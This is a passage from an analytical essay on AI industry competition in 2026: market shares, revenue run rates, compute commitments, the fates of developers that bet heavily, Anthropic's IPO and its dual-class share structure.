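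In May 2026, 41% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 39% paid OpenAI, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), which concluded from the data that businesses readily change models as performance and prices change. By October, the figures were 44.8% and 40.6%, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or half of those paying for AI, must have paid both companies. A business that pays both can shift spending from one to the other and still be counted as a customer of each.

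OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In the week ending November 22, 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, up from 7.18 trillion in a similar week a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reports that six of OpenRouter's nine most popular models were Chinese, up from one a year before. Those six handled 111 trillion tokens, more than half of the total, while the three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion.

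OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most. Its data exclude the model makers' own apps and interfaces, as well as the large cloud platforms, where American companies sell much of their output. The figures show that many developers will quickly adopt a cheap new model, but they don't show that Chinese models have half the world market.

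### New competitors with money from other businesses

A new company can compete in AI without having won earlier bets there if it has money, chips or customers from another business. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the latest example. In October 2026, 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's index paid SpaceXAI, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Kharazian expects a three-way race that will force OpenAI and Anthropic to lower their prices.

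Google's Neon model, released in late November, has also won users. Forlini reports that Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in the first days of December (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, 2026).

In the models of wealth, new entrants prevent extreme concentration only if they replace old fortunes. In AI, the entrants are companies that are already rich, such as Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Competition from them could prevent any AI start-up from dominating the market and still leave AI controlled by a few very large companies.

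### Pioneers and leaders in other industries

In many industries, the first company to sell a product has not kept its lead. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used publications from the time to identify the pioneers among about 500 brands in 50 product categories. It found that 47% of the pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was 10%. Earlier research had found that pioneers kept large market shares, but it relied on surveys of surviving companies. Those surveys missed pioneers that had gone bankrupt, and a successful latecomer might describe itself as the pioneer.

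The companies that led their markets during the early growth of sales did much better than the pioneers. Only 8% of them failed, and their average share was 28%. On average, they entered 13 years after the pioneer. Chux, for example, sold disposable diapers decades before Pampers made them a mass-market product. This pattern would be bad news for OpenAI if it were a pioneer, but it looks more like an early leader. It did not make the first chatbot or the first language model, but ChatGPT was the first product of its kind to reach a mass market.

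In *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (2007), John Sutton examined how long market leaders stay ahead. Followers of the historian Alfred Chandler held that leadership lasts a long time, while followers of the economist Joseph Schumpeter held that new companies keep displacing the old leaders. Sutton compared the market shares of Japanese manufacturers over more than two decades with a benchmark in which shares change at random, because a company that is far ahead can stay there for years even without a lasting advantage.

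For example, suppose a leader is twice the size of its only rival, with neither catch-up nor increasing returns. If yearly changes in the log ratio of their sizes have a spread of 0.1, as they might in a mature industry, the leader has an 85% chance of staying ahead throughout the next 23 years. If the spread is 0.5, the chance is 23%.

When luck matters that much, the lead changes hands often even if nothing helps rivals catch up. Frequent changes at the top of AI rankings are therefore weak evidence that leads shrink. The narrow gaps between the leading American developers are better evidence, because gaps would tend to widen over the years if nothing closed them.

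### Whether a few months' lead is enough

Defenders of increasing returns can accept the measurements of lag and still think leads matter. If customers pay mainly for the best model available, a developer that is always six months behind might earn very little, even though its models are nearly as good.

Spending data partly support this. The most expensive models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of AI spending in Ramp's October data, up from 67.7% a month earlier. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (Chen, 2026) compares OpenRouter's published shares of spending with its token counts. The largest category, with 16.2% of spending on the platform, is writing software to a specification, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned 22% of the money and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. Chinese models lead clearly in tokens but not in this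 more lucrative work. Even so, one would hardly expect a Chinese model to come second if the best model took everything.

Businesses may pay for the best model because mistakes are expensive. A program that fails can cost far more than the tokens used to write it. They have less reason to pay more for simpler work. Between June and October, customer service departments' share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% to 13.3%, and Kharazian thinks cheaper, faster models suit such work. In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that some customers were already choosing lower-cost alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model.

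Falling prices show how little protection even the leaders have. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell 21% in one month, while their total AI spending rose only 1.65%. The fall may partly reflect a move to cheaper models, but frontier models' rising share of spending suggests that this is not the main explanation. The top 1% of businesses also account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. The totals could change a great deal if these few customers changed their minds.

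Revenue also depends on staying ahead of rivals. OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. Forlini, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources, attributes this partly to the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI said its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

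Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). That growth took Anthropic past OpenAI, whose large commercial lead did not protect it from a rival with models of similar or better quality. But OpenAI's revenue stopped growing and did not collapse, so customers seem to leave more slowly than rivals take the technical lead.

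Catch-up looks strong among the few developers near the frontier. It looks much weaker among those some months behind, which win many users but less of the most valuable work. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which competition leaves AI companies with huge revenues, very thin profit margins and no monopoly power, but immense power of other kinds.

Public comparisons also leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Epoch AI's index lists an unreleased system from Google DeepMind, AI co-mathematician, but has no score for it. If the leader's internal models are six months ahead of the ones it sells, and a follower releases its best model at once, a public lag of four months would mean a real lag of ten. If both companies hold their models back for six months, the real lag is still four. Developers that give their models away to attract users probably hold them back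 for less time, so public figures are likely to understate how far these developers are behind.

Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from distilling it, but the developer forgoes sales during the months when customers would pay most. If prices fall as quickly as they have in the past, waiting six months loses most of that premium. Keeping a model private therefore makes sense mainly for a developer that expects to gain more from using it internally, for instance to automate research, than from selling it.

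## Which AI developers bet most, and what became of them

OpenAI's early bet on scaling succeeded, but one success can't show whether large bets usually put a company ahead. Answering that requires including companies that bet heavily and fell behind. It also requires deciding whether to measure a bet's size by its dollar cost, by the share of the company's resources it uses, or by how far it departs from what others in the field believe.

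### Three measures of a large bet

The companies that bet the most in dollars were already rich. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in February 2026 that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year on data centers and other long-lived assets. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion.

Those plans came to about 45% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue and about 60% of Meta's. Start-ups bet far more relative to their size. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later, it spent 55% of its revenue on them, or about $9 billion in six months.

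OpenAI's bet of 2018 to 2020 differed most from what others believed, and it was cheap. When Meta greatly increased its spending in 2025, every large laboratory was already scaling up its models, so Meta was betting an enormous sum on an idea that almost nobody in the industry disputed.

The table compares five developers. The standings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come from Epoch AI's capabilities index for October 2026. Anthropic's run rate is for October 31 and comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which took it from the company's S-1, its registration to sell shares to the public.

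| Developer | Main bet | Date and scale | Model standing in late 2026 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scaling language models before others believed in it, then very large data centers | $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019; plans for about $1.4 trillion of compute by November 2025, later reduced | Joint first in October; customers received its next model, GPT-6.2, poorly | Run rate of about $50 billion |
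| Anthropic | Models for programmers and businesses, then long compute contracts | $900.9 billion of commitments by November 2026 | Joint first in October | Run rate of about $81 billion |
| Google | Its own chips and data centers | $175–185 billion planned for 2026 | Just behind the leaders | Over $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising |
| Meta | Hiring leading researchers and building data centers | $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025; $115–135 billion planned for 2026 | Well behind | About $200 billion in 2025, almost all from advertising |
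| xAI | Building huge data centers very quickly | Colossus in 2024, then Colossus 2, the largest AI data center by September 2026 | Behind, by Elon Musk's own account | Part of SpaceX, which rents compute to Anthropic for up to $45 billion through May 2029 |

None of the three measures puts these companies in the right order. Meta is near the top in dollars bet, but its models are well behind. xAI staked a very large share of its resources and also trails. Departure from common belief does best because it picks out OpenAI, which led for years, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Five companies are also too few for a proper test. A useless measure would pick the leader one time in five by chance, and at least one of three independent useless measures would do so about half the time.

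Success also leads to larger bets, which makes the comparison harder. When Anthropic first filed confidentially to sell shares in June 2026, the investment firm InterCapital counted just over $145 billion of disclosed compute commitments by the company. By November the total in the S-1 was six times as large. Some of the increase reflects contracts that Anthropic had not previously disclosed, but it also signed new ones as its revenue grew rapidly. Someone who looked only at the November figures might conclude that these bets put Anthropic ahead and miss that they were partly a result of its lead.

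In November 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had compute commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, roughly 70 times its revenue run rate. Anthropic's largest announced project at the time, a $50 billion data center plan, was a few times its own run rate. OpenAI had bet more, both in dollars and relative to revenue, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue within months.

### Meta and xAI

Meta had released its Llama models for anyone to download, but Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. According to Altman, Meta offered some researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that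 moving too slowly was a greater risk.

Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October 2026. On Artificial Analysis's index, Muse Wonder scored 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, November 2026). The testers had not scored Muse Wonder Full. Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task, so Meta may do better with cheap models than with the most capable ones. So far its spending has made it a contender but not the leader. Meta can afford to keep trying because advertising funds the work, and a $200 billion loss would equal about a year's revenue.

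Elon Musk's xAI took a much greater risk for its size. In 122 days in 2024, it built Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 a chip, the chips alone would have cost $3 billion, half of the $6 billion xAI had raised that spring. It then doubled the number of chips and built Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026.

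xAI reached the frontier quickly but did not stay there. Musk said in November 2026 that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (November 2026). xAI had merged with SpaceX that February, and SpaceX now rents capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic. InterCapital puts the value of the deal at up to $45 billion through May 2029.

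xAI's models trail its competitors', but it did not lose everything it bet. Its data centers are still worth a great deal because AI as a whole is in demand. If demand for compute fell everywhere, xAI would lose rent from the data centers at the same time as its own AI business suffered.

### Start-ups that stopped competing

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a personal assistant called Pi. It planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which at $30,000 each would have taken about half of the money. In March 2024 it announced a model that approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute, and said Pi had a million daily users. But Pi was free, and Inflection had not found a way to earn enough from it to pay for the next model. Later that month, Microsoft hired most of its staff.

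Adept raised $350 million in March 2023 to build models that could operate other software for office workers. Fifteen months later, its founders and much of the team left for Amazon, which also licensed its technology. Adept said that continuing to train its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. AI agents that operate software have since become an important product, so Adept seems to have been right about the technology, but it ran short of money before that happened.

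Character.AI let people chat with invented characters. It had millions of users, many of them young, who paid little or nothing. In August 2024, Google licensed its technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion and rehired its founders, two former Google researchers. The company kept its app and relied more on other developers' models. Families then sued over the deaths of minors who had used the app. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) reports that Character.AI declared bankruptcy that month. In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of its former value. The company had stopped training its own large models two years earlier, so its bankruptcy is weaker evidence about the risk of betting on capability than its founders' departure is.

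These failures matter because a study of today's leaders would leave them out. Suppose 100 companies bet boldly and 100 bet cautiously. Five of the bold companies become giants and 95 fail, while one cautious company becomes a giant and 99 remain small. Someone who studied only the six giants would find that five had bet boldly and would recommend doing the same, even though 95% of the companies that bet boldly failed.

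OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI each raised more than $100 million to train general models. OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the leading developers, xAI survives inside a richer company, and the other three gave up. This count probably overstates the success rate, because less well-known start-ups may have failed without much notice.

In the wealth models, a bettor who stakes everything and loses can't bet again, but a good AI researcher whose company fails can soon be working with a much larger budget. Microsoft put Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Inflection, in charge of its consumer AI business. Noam Shazeer, who had co-founded Character.AI, became a leader of Google's Gemini project. The prospect of such a job makes a bold bet more attractive to founders than the record of their companies would suggest. These hires also move talent from failed start-ups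 to the largest companies.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022 and went bankrupt that November. Its administrators sold the stake, about 8% of the company, for around $1.3 billion in 2024. If later share issues had halved the stake, it would have been worth more than $80 billion in December 2026. FTX's losses elsewhere forced the sale before most of that rise in value.

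### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic began in 2021 and was far smaller than OpenAI for years. The table shows both companies' revenue run rates. Most of the figures come from You and Bye, OpenAI finance chief Friar, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's run rate as a multiple of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | About $2 billion | About $0.1 billion | 20 |
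| End of 2024 | About $6 billion | About $1 billion | 6 |
| End of 2025 | About $21 billion | About $9 billion | 2.3 |
| July–August 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion | 0.6 |
| October 2026 | About $50 billion | $81 billion | 0.6 |

OpenAI's run rate grew about 25-fold over this period, while Anthropic's grew about 800-fold. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, to at least $27 billion. If OpenAI's grew steadily between the end of 2025 and August, it was also about $27 billion at the end of March, so Anthropic probably overtook OpenAI that spring. By May, Anthropic was reporting $47 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

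You and Bye link the surge to coding agents, which became good enough for much more work around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic had concentrated on business customers, who pay for each use. These customers provided $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion first-half revenue (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and they could increase their spending immediately when agents improved. The growth was therefore a large win on one bet, and it resembles OpenAI's sudden growth after ChatGPT.

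Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, to $17.0 billion, according to figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz writes that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models that year and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's sales grew faster in the third quarter. But after it released GPT-6.2, both consumers and businesses spent less than it had expected in October and November, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report. Within a year, each company's growth had risen and fallen with the quality of its latest models.

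Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81 billion, the largest initial public offering in history. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. By December 4 they were trading 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini, so the company was worth about $2.2 trillion. In September 2025 it had been worth $183 billion, according to InterCapital.

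OpenAI was having more trouble raising money. Faisal reports that it was trying to complete a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after reducing both figures. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. But it was far from ruin. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. It also planned to sell shares to the public in 2027.

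Investors valued Anthropic at about 27 times its revenue run rate, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about 25 times its own. Since these multiples were similar, investors seem to have valued Anthropic more highly mainly because it had more revenue, not because they expected its lead to keep growing.

### Why the revenue figures are hard to compare

Anthropic calculates its run rate by extending 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges to a full year. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic relies on its own data and warns that the figure is neither a forecast nor revenue under standard accounting rules. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. A run rate can far exceed recorded revenue when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its recorded revenue for the year was under $4.6 billion.

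The companies also account differently for sales through partners. Anthropic books sales through cloud marketplaces gross, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) points out. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats Amazon's share as a cost. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in April 2026 that OpenAI counts only its own share of what Microsoft sells. She argued that Anthropic's method added about $8 billion to its run rate, then about $30 billion.

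The accounting difference is too small to reverse the ranking. If Dresser was right and the same proportion still applied in October, Anthropic's run rate would fall from $81 billion to about $59 billion, still above OpenAI's. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At 40%, these sales would be worth $32 billion a year, and the cloud companies would have to keep nearly all of that to bring Anthropic down to OpenAI's level. On OpenAI's accounting method, however, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI a month or two later.

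### How much compute a developer can safely buy

Data centers take time to build, so a developer must order compute a year or two before it needs it. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more, given how soon he expected extremely capable AI. Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and nearly $10 billion in 2025. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But he said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year on that assumption and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, and no hedge could prevent that.

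A developer that signs a compute contract is committing revenue that it only expects to have, so Amodei could be right about the technology and still ruin the company by being a year too early. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach about $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the compute bill.

Anthropic's results since then support his caution. Its revenue run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, still above the $60 billion to $70 billion that tenfold growth would have produced, but it had risen only 25% in three months. At that pace it would reach about $94 billion at the end of 2026 and $230 billion a year later. If Anthropic had ordered $1 trillion of compute for 2028, it would face a shortfall of more than $750 billion unless revenue growth sped up sharply again.

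Amodei said in December 2025 that buying too little compute could send customers to competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said Anthropic planned around a revenue scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expected higher revenue about nine times in ten.

How cautious this is depends on the price of extra compute at short notice. Suppose that a unit costs c if a developer orders it years ahead, whether or not it uses it, and c + m if it waits until it needs the unit. Ordering ahead is cheaper on average when

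probability of needing the unit > c / (c + m)

If short-notice compute costs 50% more than compute ordered ahead, the developer minimizes its expected cost by ordering ahead every unit it has at least a two-thirds chance of needing. This covers demand up to about the 33rd percentile. Stopping at the 10th percentile minimizes expected cost only if the premium is about 11%. If the premium is higher, a developer that stops there pays more on average in return for a lower risk of ruin.

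Anthropic paid such a premium in 2026. Rijo reports that it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, which the company said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. This expense and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations were the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss. Anthropic would have made a profit that quarter if it had not underestimated its own growth. If it had overestimated its growth by as much, it would have been paying for compute it didn't need for years.

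### Commitments compared with revenue

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely because they cover different contracts and dates. PYMNTS gave $518 billion in September 2026. Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with chip leases, while Mowshowitz gave roughly $800 billion. The total was $895.4 billion in the first amendment to the S-1, on November 2, and $900.9 billion in the second, on November 10. The last figure includes leases that have not yet begun, and almost all of it is for compute and related infrastructure.

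Anthropic had thus committed to spending about 11 times its run rate, but over almost two decades. By EconoTimes' figures, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and the cumulative total reaches $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments would average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030 and $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045.

If revenue stayed at $81 billion, Anthropic could cover the first year's commitments and have about $10 billion left for everything else. To cover the average for the next three years, it would need 44% more revenue, a small increase compared with the ninefold growth in its run rate in the first ten months of 2026. Mowshowitz also calculates that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion, and the share offering added most of another $81 billion.

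A fall in revenue would be far more dangerous. If Anthropic's revenue halved and stayed there, and it had to pay every commitment in full but had no other costs, its reserves of about $210 billion would last a little over three years. Other costs would shorten that time, while cancelled contracts and new investment would lengthen it.

OpenAI's position is harder to measure because it has not published a comparable filing. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030, much less than Altman's earlier figure of $1.4 trillion over eight years. The $600 billion is 12 times OpenAI's run rate in November. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 are less than 6 times its own run rate, but this comparison understates Anthropic's likely spending, because OpenAI's figure covers all its planned spending and Anthropic will probably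 sign more contracts before 2030.

### Long contracts and customers who can leave

Some of Anthropic's contracts are "take-or-pay", so it must pay for capacity even if it does not use it. Under these contracts, it owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so construction delays would also delay its payments.

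Most of Anthropic's customers have made no such promise. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, little more than 1% of the spending it had committed to by November. It has tried to narrow this gap by offering discounts to businesses that agree to minimum spending over several years.

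The Colossus contracts are an exception to the long commitments. Either side can end them with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company. Anthropic can therefore leave if demand falls, but a direct competitor can also cut off part of Anthropic's compute when demand is high. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

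### Who pays if a bet fails

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested but don't have to repay its debts. Suppose the owners put $10 billion into a project and the company borrows another $30 billion without interest. The project is equally likely to end up worth $64 billion or $10 billion, so it turns $40 billion into $37 billion on average. The owners keep $34 billion after repaying the loan if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average, they get back $17 billion for their $10 billion even though the project loses money, because the lenders lose an average of $10 billion.

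Lenders who understand this will ask for a larger repayment. To break even in the example, they would need $50 billion if the project succeeded. The owners would then expect only $7 billion and would not go ahead. Outside money encourages reckless bets when lenders underestimate the risk or have other reasons to lend.

Some of Anthropic's backers also sell to it, which gives them other reasons to support it. The chip company Broadcom, for example, provides financing that lets Anthropic put off paying part of its chip rent. Interest accumulates at 9% a year without requiring cash payments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic used all $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. The arrangement protects Anthropic from running out of cash early but makes a later failure more expensive for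 both companies.

Backers can also limit their exposure as they invest. Amazon has capped its stake at 12%, and Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Anthropic is therefore least likely to receive that money when its revenue is low and it needs funding most.

Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and earn money from distributing its models. Strauss and O'Reilly object that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each cloud company or earns through each. Without those figures, investors can't tell how much of its revenue depends on companies that also profit from its spending. A fall in demand for AI would simultaneously hurt Anthropic's sales, its suppliers' income and the value of their stakes in the company.

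The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to global financial risks. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026), the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble more likely to spread. It also considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, even after recent falls, and dependent on AI companies earning the profits investors expected.

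Markets reacted this way on a small scale on December 4, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Forlini reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia fell 8%, although its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee the day before had also worried investors. In a longer slump, companies with other income might be the ones that survived. Google and Meta could pay for their data centers with advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on their cash and on investors who had just lost money on AI.

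## Whether commercial success becomes lasting influence

A company can have plenty of cash and customers without much influence over how people build, use and govern AI. Revenue is what customers pay the company, market value is what investors think it is worth, and capability is what its models can do. All three can help a company gain influence, but they can also change a great deal while the company's influence stays the same.

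CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose as high as $114.99 on their first day of trading, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, then fell to about $95 by early afternoon. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which implies about 18 billion shares. Anthropic therefore lost roughly $360 billion of market value within hours, with no comparable change in its models or customers.

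### How companies gain influence

Customers who depend on a model also depend on the rules its developer sets. Anthropic told investors that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with it over the year to the third quarter of 2026, over 12 times as many as a year earlier. If Anthropic changes what Claude will do, those customers' staff are affected too. But many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could move work from one to the other if they disliked a new rule.

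Developers also gain influence when others adopt their methods, even if they have little revenue. Anthropic was still a small business in September 2023, when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy setting out the safety measures it would take as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. California now requires large developers to publish such frameworks. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside data and software. OpenAI, then several times Anthropic's size, adopted it four months later.

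A developer with a capability that others lack can decide who gets to use it. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding software flaws to release to everyone. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. A developer loses this control as competitors catch up, and open-weight models have been only four to seven months behind in cyber abilities.

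Money can also pay for lobbying and election campaigns, but this worked badly in 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November elections, while groups that favor AI safety did well. It did not conclude that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry could easily have spent more, since $100 million is less than a day of OpenAI's revenue at its late-2026 rate.

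### How long each asset lasts

| Asset | What happens if its owner makes no new bet |
|---|---|
| Diversified wealth | It usually grows, and heirs can inherit it |
| Shares in one AI company | Their value depends on the company's next models |
| A frontier model | The price of the same capability falls about 92% in a year |
| Customers | Many can leave with little notice, though they tend to leave slowly |
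| Founders' special voting rights | They last as long as the company's charter allows |
| A technical standard | It lasts as long as others use it, even if its creator falls behind |

Someone who sells shares in an AI company and buys a broad index fund no longer has to be right about AI. If the fund returns 4% a year after inflation, the money doubles in 18 years. Their heirs can hold the fund without knowing anything about the business that paid for it.

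A developer can't hold a capability lead in this way. Because prices fall so quickly, it has to keep betting on new models. Suppose it releases two major models a year and each has a 90% chance of keeping it at the frontier. Its chance of staying there for five straight years is only about 35%.

People can gain lasting influence from a temporary lead by turning it into wealth while investors still value it highly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at that price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. If the fund gradually sold its shares and spread the money across other investments, it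 could pay for work on AI long after Anthropic's models stopped leading, but it would have only a donor's influence and could not decide what a leading model refuses to do.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public without giving the buyers control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, some with only financial rights and others with only voting rights.

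| Holder | Economic stake | General shareholder votes | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | About 9% of the company, through Class A shares | 50.1% through a single Class F share, plus their Class A votes | Decide who fills the board seats that the trust does not |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board through a single Class T share |
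| Public and other Class A holders | Economic rights in proportion to their shares | At most 49.9%, including the founders' Class A votes | None |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Same economic rights per share, through Class N | None, except where the law requires them | Can sell shares that then gain votes |
| Employees | None through Class E, their special voting class | None | Vote on certain limited matters |

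If the founders gave away 80% of their shares, they would own about 2% of the company but still control 50.1% of the general votes. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Google's stake was worth about $135 billion, or 14% of the company. That was more than the seven founders' combined stake, but Google's shares carry almost no votes.

Founders normally lose control as they raise money. If every share has one vote, founders who start with the whole company and sell new shares amounting to 20% of it in each funding round have 51% of the votes after three rounds and 41% after four. After ten rounds they own 11%, slightly more than Anthropic's founders do now. A share like Class F gives them 50.1% of the votes however many ordinary shares the company issues. Anthropic created this share just before the offering, and investors still paid more than the expected price range.

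This arrangement is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, the stocks of technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founder control may not be the reason, because the founders of the most promising companies are also the ones who can insist on it.

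Special voting rights can let founders keep their influence after a failed bet. In the wealth models, a person who loses money has less weight in later rounds, but Anthropic's founders could make a very expensive mistake and keep the same 50.1% of the votes, as long as the company survived. Shareholders could sell, which would lower the share price and make new funding more expensive, but they could not outvote the founders.

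However, a majority of the founders must agree on how to use the Class F share, or its votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. Lichtenberg adds that the share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The founders' heirs cannot simply inherit control the way they could inherit money.

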